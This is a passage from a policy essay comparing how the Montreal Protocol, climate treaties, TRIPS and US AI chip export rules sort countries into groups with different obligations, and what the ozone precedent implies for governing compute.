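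- Kazakhstan wanted to move the other way. It asked to join Annex I in 1999, and stood to gain, because its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy and it could have sold the unused part of a target. The parties agreed to treat it as an Annex I country under Kyoto but not under the convention. It got a target only in the second round, for 2013 to 2020, and the amendment containing that round took effect on the last day of 2020.

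Argentina announced in 1998 that it wanted a voluntary target. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, explain that the rules allowed one only if Argentina joined Annex I. Joining might have cost it development aid, and other developing countries feared they would be pressured to do the same.

*Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) suggested that official groups can create new conflicts between countries. Castro and Kammerer later tested this on 62,097 exchanges between governments, taken from daily summaries of the climate talks from 1995 to 2013. For example, when the European Union proposed in 1999 to widen participation in emission limits, China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. The researchers coded this reply as opposition to the EU and as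 cooperation between China and India.

Two countries on the same side of the divide were 7 to 27 per cent more likely to cooperate than two on opposite sides, after allowing for income, emissions, trade, region and several other factors. The effect was strongest between developing countries discussing emission cuts. The coefficients in the fuller model imply that their odds of cooperating were then about 12 times the odds for two countries on opposite sides, compared with 2.4 times on other subjects. Cooperation within each group did not increase over the years, as it should have if a growing group identity had caused the effect. Castro and Kammerer conclude that developing countries were mainly protecting their exemption.

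The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, dates from 1964, so some of their unity is older than the lists. Controlling for membership of the bloc weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The data also show how governments talked in open meetings, not what they would have accepted without the lists.

Developing countries defend their status under the Montreal Protocol too, as the argument over Palestine's request showed. But a deadlock under the Protocol would have left the 2010 end date for CFCs in place, whereas the exemption from climate limits continued when the climate talks stalled.

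### From lists to national pledges

The industrial countries' commitments under the Kyoto Protocol were also temporary, since the first targets expired in 2012. The United States never ratified Kyoto. Its Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any treaty that bound industrial countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. Canada left in 2012, Japan and Russia took no targets in the second round, and none of the four lost any trade as a result.

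The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists. Every country now submits its own pledge, which Rajamani calls "self-differentiation". Governments have to explain why their pledges are fair and ambitious, but the review every five years covers only collective progress, so it cannot be used to determine that a particular country has done too little.

The Paris Agreement ended the formal division between developed and developing countries without giving the two groups a common limit. China aims for net zero emissions before 2060 and India by 2070, while most industrial countries have chosen 2050. The later dates for China and India resemble the delays that the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries, but each government picked its own date and can change it.

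In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice tried to settle which states count as developed or developing. It held that a state's status "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. It also described a middle group of countries that have developed considerably since 1992 and can now do more. Judge Xue objected that the court had no criteria for this group, which by her count included 110 states. Rajamani, who was external counsel for Vanuatu in the case, replies that none of the categories in the climate treaties has criteria. She still expects the opinion to have limited effect under the Paris Agreement, because each state decides for itself whether it belongs in the middle group.

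### TRIPS and the dates that held

TRIPS took effect in January 1995, and every WTO member had to accept it. Industrial countries had one year to bring their laws into line. Developing countries had until January 2000, with five more years for products they had not previously patented. *After the second extension of the transition period for LDCs* (Hold and Mercurio, 2013) reports that the extra five years mattered most for medicines and farm chemicals. Indian firms could keep making cheap copies of drugs patented in other countries until 2005. Until then, India had to accept patent applications and keep them in a "mailbox" for later examination.

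The parties never moved these dates. India's government issued the new patent rules in the last week of December 2004, and parliament then passed them into law, with a clause refusing patents on minor changes to known drugs. Brazil gave up most of its extra time and began granting drug patents in 1997.

Trade pressure explains this better than money does. Article 67 promised developing countries technical and financial help, but Hold and Mercurio find its wording too vague to impose a particular duty on anyone. The United States applied trade pressure in 1992, while the agreement was still under negotiation, by withdrawing tariff preferences from Indian pharmaceutical products. Industrial countries also offered better access to their markets for farm goods and textiles. After 1995, a WTO member that broke the rules risked a legal case and eventually higher tariffs on its exports. The United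 States won such a case in 1997, when a WTO panel found that India had not set up its mailbox properly.

So an automatic date and a credible trade penalty can be enough without a fund. Complying was easier than in the CFC phase-out in one respect, because a government can pass a patent law without replacing factory equipment. But India met the date even though the law was costly for its drug makers and for patients who relied on their copies.

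### The deadline that kept moving

The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, had ten years to comply with TRIPS, until January 2006. Article 66.1, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Transitional Periods*, also provides that the council of WTO members that oversees TRIPS "shall" extend the period on a "duly motivated request". The council has done so three times.

| Decision | What the poorest countries asked for | New end date |
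|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2005 | 15 more years | 1 July 2013 |
| 11 June 2013 | As long as a country stays in the category | 1 July 2021 |
| 29 June 2021 | As long as a country stays in the category, plus 12 years | 1 July 2034 |

The latest decision brings the transition to 38 and a half years instead of ten, and the countries kept their right to ask for more time. Hold and Mercurio trace the first two decisions, and the WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) contains the third. An account by the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, describes the 2021 request. A separate exemption for medicines runs until 2033, according to IP-Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015).

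Each time the least-developed countries (LDCs) asked for more time to implement TRIPS, industrial countries resisted and then agreed to a shorter extension than the one requested. IP-Watch's *LDCs Agree To Shorter Extension For TRIPS Implementation* (2005) reported that in 2005 some industrial countries wanted to decide country by country and review each one's progress. Others offered five years. The LDCs had asked for fifteen, and the two sides compromised on seven and a half. The third extension came two days before the previous one expired.

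These terms lasted longer partly because the poorest countries were scheduled to go from almost no obligations to nearly all of them on a single day, with no intermediate steps. Interim cuts like the Montreal Protocol's would have shown much earlier that few of these countries were preparing.

The countries also never received much help. The 2005 decision asked each of them to report its needs by January 2008 so that donors could respond. By July 2013, only eight of the 34 had done so, and they got little response. Bangladesh asked for about $71 million with a one-page budget, while Uganda submitted a detailed $2 million programme. Hold and Mercurio describe a circle in which the poorest countries said they could have complied if they had received more help, and donors said they would have given more if the countries had treated the reform as a priority. The Multilateral Fund avoided this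 problem by paying in instalments.

The poorest countries also risked nothing by being late. Hold and Mercurio argue that no government would gain from suing them, because their markets are so small, and that a case over medicines or seeds would be a public relations disaster. They suggest that instead of extending the deadline, members should have let it pass and promised not to sue for a set period, which would at least have acknowledged that the countries were not complying. They doubt that the poorest countries will ever have to comply.

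There is a good case for the extensions. Countries with few inventors mostly pay to use foreign patents and earn little from their own, so stronger protection may slow their development. The South Centre (2021), a think tank of developing countries, regretted that the last extension was shorter than requested. If an obligation is wrong for a country at its stage of development, postponing it is better than enforcing it. By contrast, few governments disputed after 1990 that every country should eventually stop using CFCs.

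The TRIPS record also complicates Castro and Kammerer's advice to set clear criteria and rules for leaving a favoured group. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a more successful model, but it has no rule for leaving. The UN's category of least developed countries has both criteria and such a rule. The UN reviews the category's members every three years by income, human resources and economic vulnerability, and a country that leaves loses the TRIPS exemption. Yet the deadline for those that remain has been extended three times, so a rule for leaving doesn't end the delay for them.

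The table compares the three groups on the five conditions.

| Condition | Climate, under the lists | TRIPS, developing countries | TRIPS, least developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketable substitutes | Few that could compete with coal and oil | Some firms able to develop or license drugs | Very few such firms |
| Early money | Aid, but no limits to tie it to | Vague promise | Vague promise, little paid |
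| Falling value of delay | No trade penalty | WTO cases and tariffs | Almost no risk of a case |
| Automatic end date | None | Yes | Extended on request |
| Trusted review | Yes, by the UN's scientific panel | WTO members examined new laws | Few countries reported |
| Result | Exemption lasted about 20 years | Dates held | Date moved three times |

Climate had the most elaborate scientific review of the three and still produced no end date.

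### Was ozone simply a cheaper problem?

A sceptic can explain most of this without any of the five conditions, by arguing that governments keep cheap promises and postpone expensive ones, whatever the treaty says about dates. CFCs were a small industry, while coal, oil and gas supply most of the world's energy. Between 1991 and 2023, contributors promised the Multilateral Fund about $4.7 billion in new money. In 2009 industrial countries promised developing ones more than twenty times that total every year, $100 billion in annual climate finance by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first reached that sum in 2022. According to Sunstein's comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the United States expected to gain far more from Montreal than it paid and to lose heavily under Kyoto.

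Cost clearly matters, but it does not explain several outcomes. Russia missed its CFC deadline even though closing its factories was cheap by international standards. India met its 2005 date for drug patents although the change threatened a large national industry. The poorest countries' deadline was repeatedly postponed, though rich countries could easily have afforded the help they had promised. Dugoua's patent data also indicate that the low cost of replacing CFCs was not known in advance.

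Cost also cannot explain why the climate exemption covered countries that could have paid. South Korea and Mexico stayed exempt after joining the OECD in the 1990s, and so did Singapore and Qatar after becoming richer than most countries without the exemption. If the 1992 convention had given every developing country a later start date instead of an exemption, these governments would have had to ask for more time, whereas in practice other governments had to ask them to give theirs up.

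The sceptic can answer that cost shaped the design. Developing countries accepted a date for ending CFCs because they could see roughly what it would cost, and in 1992 nobody could have told India what it would cost to stop burning coal. The Kigali Amendment supports this answer. In 2016, a year after governments gave up on common limits in Paris, they agreed to dated limits for developing countries on HFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, though with new delays. They have never set such dates for carbon dioxide. Dated limits were possible for HFCs because these were a few industrial chemicals with replacements on the way, and the treaty already had a fund and the power to restrict trade.

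## How have countries been sorted for access to AI chips?

Advanced AI chips, like HFCs, come from a few companies, so a government that can regulate those companies can limit who buys the chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the chips that train and run large AI models. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Because these chips depend on American technology, the United States applies its export law to them even when foreign companies make and sell them.

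Chips are also easy to count. They cross borders as cargo, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them, with a large power supply, to train a leading model. Controlling a finished model is harder, because a thief can copy its "weights", the numbers that training produces, and immediately send them anywhere. Buyers can still get around chip controls, though, and Chinese companies have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover.

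### Three groups of countries

The United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022 and extended the limits to several dozen other countries a year later. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer had its headquarters.

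- Eighteen allies faced almost no limits. They were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would not pass them on or rent out enough computing power for outsiders to train the most advanced models.
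- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could expect a refusal, as could Macau.
- All other countries could buy chips up to a ceiling. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of these capped countries at about 120, but subtracting the other two groups from the UN's membership leaves about 150.

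Headquarters mattered more than location. A Polish company's data centre in Berlin did not get Germany's terms, because Poland was a capped country.

The Bureau gave two criteria for the list of allies. The government had to have measures that prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI in the common security interests of the United States and its partners. Wealth and stage of development were not criteria, so Switzerland and Kenya were in the same group.

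### The unit and the ceilings

The Bureau set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some smaller chips with high performance for their size. Measuring allowances in TPP, like weighting chemicals by ozone-depleting potential, stopped buyers from getting around a limit by switching to a stronger product, because a chip twice as fast used up twice as much of the allowance.

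The table converts the main limits for capped countries into H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. This matches a TechCrunch estimate that 750 H100s amount to 12 million TPP, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

| Limit | Million TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,000 |
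| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 | 99,000 |
| An authorised company, per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| An authorised company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The national ceiling was a single limit for all three years, and chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted toward it. It was about half the size of the 100,000-H100 cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024.

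Every capped country had the same ceiling, regardless of population. India could have had about 35 of these chips per million people and Malta about 90,000. The flat ceiling allowed populous countries the least per person, whereas the Montreal Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person had favoured them.

A government could have raised its ceiling by up to 100 per cent by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The Bureau would then have put the country on a separate list, but the country would not have become one of the eighteen allies.

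### Authorised companies

A company could get far more chips than its country's ceiling allowed if the Bureau approved it as a "validated end user". Applicants had to accept security conditions and disclose any ties to governments or militaries in the embargoed countries. Several US agencies reviewed each application.

Companies from capped countries could apply for a national authorisation, which gave the holder a separate allowance in each country where it operated. These allowances did not count against the national ceiling, and a country could host several authorised companies. In the second quarter of 2025, a single company's allowance in one country was 949.5 million TPP, which was more than the country's basic ceiling, and by 2027 it would have been more than six times that ceiling. The national ceiling therefore mattered most to countries without a company that could pass the review.

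Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres in most of the world. They could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing power in capped countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one.

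This gave American companies an advantage in countries where local competitors had no authorisation. A government that wanted a large data centre could either help a domestic company through the American review or invite in an American company.

### Reviews, criteria and end dates

The Bureau set the allowances only up to the end of 2027 and said it could not fix later amounts because security needs, world politics and the industry were changing too quickly. It promised to review the amounts every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but this did not commit the United States to reconsider which countries were capped.

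The rule gave no date on which the capped countries would reach the allies' terms. Its criteria for joining the allies contained no figures, so a government could not work out how close it was to qualifying or what it still had to do. The Bureau did not explain why it had left particular countries off the list. A capped country knew its limits for three years but had no assurance about what would follow.

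The Bureau also meant the company allowances to lag the frontier by about twelve months, "or one generation", based on its estimate of how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models. Each delay for Article 5 parties ended on a date written into the treaty, whereas the chip allowances followed a moving frontier. If the Bureau had kept to this method after 2027, companies in capped countries would have stayed a year behind indefinitely.

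Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, defended the rule as a way to build a "trusted technological ecosystem". The lag would also have given the United States time to study the dangers of each generation of models before large clusters spread.

### Objections and rescission

The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members on the list of allies and capped chip sales to the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. On the day the White House announced it, the European Commission said it was concerned about limits on some member states, and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

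Nvidia also objected, calling the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and saying it would stifle competition without making the United States safer, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia stood to lose sales, but its complaint about bureaucracy had some basis, since the rule added a licence requirement for most of the world to catch diversion in far fewer places.

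The Trump administration dropped the scheme on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two main reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025): the requirements would have burdened companies and stifled American innovation, and they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". It did not name the countries.

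The Bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, exporters still needed licences under the older controls for China, most of the Middle East and any company with a Chinese parent. No company ever had to comply with the ceilings, so there is no evidence of how they would have worked.

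### The rules in December 2026

The present controls depend on the destination, where the buyer is headquartered and, since 19 November 2026, who uses the chips remotely. They set no national ceilings. Before November, exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all Article 5 parties under the Montreal Protocol, because the Bureau saw a high risk that chips sent there would reach prohibited users.

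In these five countries, recipients with an American parent company need no licence if their suppliers report to the Bureau every month. An American company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Bureau can add more countries. The 2025 rule would have capped chip sales to Poland and some other close American partners, but they need no licence for ordinary purchases.

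Far fewer countries face restrictions than under the Diffusion Framework, but the restricted countries have less certainty about supply. Under the framework, a capped country would have known how many chips it could buy by 2027. Malaysia now has no published allowance, and its companies depend on decisions about individual licences.

The November rule also covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not import chips had been able to use them through data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the change is meant to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If a data centre will not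 supply enough information about its customers, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knew. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

The legal basis for this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Bureau had advised that providing computing power was not an export. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so its terms may change.

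The United States eased China's access to some AI chips in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100. Sellers must show that the exports will not reduce supplies to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The Bureau argued that such sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

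The clearest government-to-government deal is with the United Arab Emirates, another wealthy Article 5 party. The two governments signed a framework on AI cooperation in May 2025, the same month the United States dropped the Diffusion Framework. According to an announcement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, the United States moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for its export controls in July 2026. It let the Emirati government and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that the upgrade also covered technology for oil and gas production.

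The Bureau cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its investment in AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States. But the November rule requires a licence for chips going to the UAE unless only preapproved entities take part in the sale, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

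### The two designs compared

Article 5 status gives a country easier terms than the general rule, so governments have asked for it. Under the Diffusion Framework, capped countries had tighter terms than the allies, so their governments had reason to want to leave the capped group. The United States could also change a country's position without any other government's agreement, as it did for the UAE.

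The same freedom made the scheme easy to abandon. A new administration ended it by announcement four months after it was published, whereas no single government could postpone the Article 5 dates.

| | Diffusion Framework | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US Commerce Department, with other US agencies | The parties together, with developing countries voting |
| Entry test | Any country neither on the list of allies nor under a US arms embargo; the two criteria for allies had no figures | Recognition as a developing country, and consumption below 0.3 kg per person |
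| End date | Allowances set to the end of 2027; no date for equal terms | A fixed date for each chemical, such as 2010 for CFCs; none for the status itself |
| Money | None for capped countries | Grants from the Multilateral Fund for agreed extra costs |
| Appeal | Companies could appeal against a refused licence within the Commerce Department, but governments could only comment on the rule or lobby for a change | A country can ask the Meeting of the Parties to change its classification |

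## Would the same conditions hold for compute?

Article 5 gave developing countries looser limits than everyone else, and the limits tightened on dates already written into the treaty. Under chip controls, restricted countries instead start with tighter terms than others and get equal terms only if the United States loosens them. No government has tried Article 5's method on compute, so any judgement about whether it would work is an inference from the ozone record.

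### Who has to keep the promise

By joining the Protocol, India in effect promised to stop using CFCs by 2010. As the date approached, India was the country with a reason to want more time, and the other parties could discourage it from asking by withholding the next instalment of a grant, restricting trade or refusing to change the schedule.

A promise to end chip controls would bind the supplier instead. Suppose the United States told Malaysia in 2027 that its companies would get the same terms as British ones in 2032. When the date came, American officials would have to give up a restriction they might still find useful. If they kept it, Malaysia could do little. It pays no grants it could withhold, and a trade ban of its own would probably hurt Malaysia more than the United States. Also, if nobody acts, an Article 5 limit tightens on schedule, while a chip control without an end date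 stays in force.

The Protocol did contain one promise by strong countries to weaker ones, to pay for their transition. They largely kept it because they needed something in return, since CFCs from new factories in India and China could have cancelled out their own cuts. A promise to loosen chip controls would probably be believable too if the restricted country had something the United States wanted. The United Arab Emirates came close to this with its investments and guarantees against diversion, but the better terms it won lasted only four months before the November rule cut them back.

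The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer parallel to chip controls. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate disarmament. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) cites the sharing of technology as a precedent for AI. The disarmament commitment had no deadline, and all five powers still have nuclear weapons.

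### Substitutes

Substitutes for CFCs helped the treaty because they let firms obey the ban and stay in business, whereas substitutes for American chips help buyers get around export controls. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, already makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's in China. Dugoua found that the prospect of a ban on CFCs made research on replacements worthwhile, and the same reasoning suggests that export controls make it worthwhile to build rivals to Nvidia. If so, the controls will restrict buyers less the longer they last.

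More efficient models can also replace chips. The Paris Peace Forum, which helped publish a memo on the subject, cites DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came near the frontier at much lower cost. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which co-wrote the memo, argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing power and build competitive models within a few years. But it expects they would have to invest far more to keep up as the frontier moves. Because efficiency gains make it cheaper to match last year's models, a restricted country can catch up with an old model more easily than with the newest.

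Producers' interests differ too. DuPont could sell replacements for the chemicals the treaty banned, so it gained from a firm deadline. Nvidia loses sales when a government limits its exports. American cloud companies may gain from the limits, which hold back local competitors in Malaysia and Brazil. The cloud companies therefore have less reason than DuPont had to want the unequal period to end on time.

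For a treaty against dangerous AI, a substitute would be a system that earned most of the same revenue without the danger. Developers sell less capable models, but customers pay for capability, and governments have no agreed test for telling a dangerous model from a safe one.

### Money

Contributors promised the Multilateral Fund about $4.7 billion in new money for 1991 to 2023. If the whole budget for 2024–2026 was also new money, the total is almost $5.7 billion. Investors put about 45 times as much, $258.7 billion of venture capital, into AI in 2025 alone, according to OECD figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). That excludes the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest technology companies spend on data centres from their own revenue. At $400 billion a year, those companies would take about five days to spend what contributors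 promised the Fund over 36 years.

The Fund could be small because it paid only the extra cost of changing a gas, not the cost of the refrigerator factories themselves. A fund that aimed at equal access to compute would have to pay for the chips, the buildings and the electricity. If an H100 costs $30,000, the 49,000 that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed a capped country over three years would cost about $1.5 billion. Four such purchases would cost more than the Multilateral Fund's contributors have promised in total. The need for grants would also continue, because a data centre needs new chips every few years, whereas a refrigerator factory needs converting only once.

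Money could still pay for administering an agreement, as the Multilateral Fund pays for national ozone offices. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests auctioning permits and using the revenue for audits and safety testing in countries that lack the capacity.

### Trade leverage

Suppliers of advanced chips could apply more pressure than CFC suppliers could. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989, but no country can yet make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines.

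Any country could escape the Protocol's trade ban by joining on the same terms as other members of its group. Countries have no such standard way to escape chip controls. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. The department will decide which countries those are. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule abolished the approval scheme for data centres, which had been one way for a foreign operator to earn better terms.

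The US government can cut off access to finished models as well as chips. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, which then had to disable both. Such controls work quickly, but foreign customers who have lost access once will doubt any promise of lasting access and have more reason to pay for an alternative.

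A treaty could use the same leverage differently. If the main chip-producing countries agreed to supply only members, most governments would have a strong reason to join. The difficulty would be China, which has been building its own supply and could sell to other outsiders if it stayed out. The United States and the European Community could nearly bring the Montreal Protocol's trade rules into force by themselves, but an AI treaty would probably need both the United States and China from the start.

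### An automatic end date

The United States could write an end date into an export rule, but the agency that writes a rule can also rewrite it. The Diffusion Framework gave companies four months to comply, and the government dropped it before that deadline. Its replacement may not be much more stable. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. A date in an act of Congress would be harder to change. A treaty that gave the restricted countries a vote, as the Protocol's double majority does, would be even harder to change, but the United States would have to give up control over its own exports.

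An end date for restrictions might be easier to keep if it were set for each type of chip rather than for each country. If every chip could be sold anywhere three years after its launch, restricted countries could plan ahead, and American companies would keep their lead because they would have moved on to newer chips. The United States has already done something similar case by case. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which was no longer the company's best chip.

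But restricted countries would never catch up under such a rule. If the performance of the best chip doubles every two years, a buyer three years behind needs almost three times as many chips for the same work and uses more electricity. Each delay would end on schedule, but the gap would stay the same size, much as countries keep their Article 5 status after each Article 5 delay expires.

### Shared harm and rivalry

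No government benefited when the ozone layer thinned over another country, but many think they benefit from leading in AI. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, reports both remarks.

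The politics of 1987 were also more favourable because the United States pressed for deep cuts in CFCs even though it was their largest user. On AI, the leading country has resisted international limits. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, notes that the governments pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI rather than host the companies that lead it.

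But concern about shared harm is growing. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders backed a call in September 2026 for mandatory testing and for exploring a new UN institution. The United States and China were not among them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither government signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", although OpenAI and Anthropic did.

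A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published its first preliminary report in July 2026, which listed cyberattacks and systems that could become difficult to control among the risks of AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The Protocol's panels had more influence because they advised parties that already had controls and a yearly meeting at which to tighten them. Governments may still come to agree on the harm, since they were also unsure about ozone when those talks began.

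*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of security agreements, recommends borrowing from the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's. The two sides had roughly equal arsenals and accepted the same limits, so neither needed the other to move first or to wait.

### Counting chips

Customs officers can count chips more easily than scientists can measure chemical leaks, and governments can use processing performance as a common unit. But the Protocol's formula for consumption assumes that a country uses what it keeps. That assumption fits compute poorly, because a chip works for years and its owner can rent it to someone on another continent.

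Suppose one country imports 10,000 chips and rents 6,000 of them to companies in a second country, which has imported 2,000 of its own. Customs records would show 10,000 chips for the first country and 2,000 for the second, but the first would be using 4,000 and the second 8,000.

The American rule of November 2026 tries to solve this by basing its controls on who uses the chips. If a data centre starts renting out installed chips to Chinese companies above the rule's threshold, its owner needs American permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule works only if the data centre knows who ultimately owns its customers.

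Even for physical chips, it can be unclear which sales the rules allow. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to buy advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let them buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

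Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 by sampling air far from the factories, and no such test exists for compute. The closest equivalent is probably measuring electricity use. With servers and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 draws about 140 megawatts and is hard to hide. But the American remote-access rule begins at 750 chips, which need only about one megawatt, no more than many ordinary factories. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Outsiders would then depend on what the host country chose to publish, as they do with the Protocol's consumption reports.

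A fixed limit on compute also gets weaker with time. A tonne of CFC-12 did the same damage in 2010 as in 1990, but developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations because that is what a dangerous model takes today. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 running at full speed would need about 116 days. If better methods halve the requirement every year, the same model will take about a thousandth of the computing after ten years, and ten chips could train it in about the same time.

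A procedure like the Protocol's adjustments would let the parties lower the limit without ratifying a new treaty. To keep up in this example, they would have to halve it every year, and it would soon apply to university laboratories and small firms. The World Economic Forum article makes a related point: "Compute is not harm." The Protocol weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroyed, but a chip's processing power does not indicate whether its owner is developing a weapon or forecasting the weather.

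### What writers on AI take from the Protocol

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, credits the Protocol's success to clear science, available alternatives and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. Like similar works, it leaves out the schedules that gave those countries more time. It suggests similar cooperation on AI safety research, with compensation for countries or companies that safety measures put at a disadvantage, but notes that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

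*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent for a single international body that would build the most advanced AI while its members, who would share the benefits, banned everyone else from doing so. The phase-out is a better precedent for the ban than for the single body, because the Protocol's parties never restricted production to one producer, and many chemical companies competed to sell the replacements. The paper also cites the TRIPS agreement as having allowed developing countries to make lifesaving medicines. That describes the exceptions and delays in TRIPS, but the agreement's main purpose was to strengthen patents.

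The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns on the effects of technology, made the popular version of the case in a podcast with Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who studied the ozone hole. The episode page, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), says that representatives of 198 nations agreed in Montreal in 1987. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the treaty there that September, and 198 is today's membership. The error obscures the part of the history that matters most for AI, because many of the others joined only after the parties had added the Fund and after the trade bans had begun to take effect.

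A commenter under Dlal's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the ozone treaty is a poor guide to climate change or AI because CFC production was concentrated in a few plants and substitution was simple. A reply points out that governments still had to act together, and that only a handful of companies build leading AI models. The reply is right about concentration, and the chip supply is even more concentrated. The first commenter has the stronger case on substitution, although Dugoua's patent data show that substitutes were much less ready in 1987 than the objection implies. Neither comment covers rivalry, which probably matters more than concentration or substitution.

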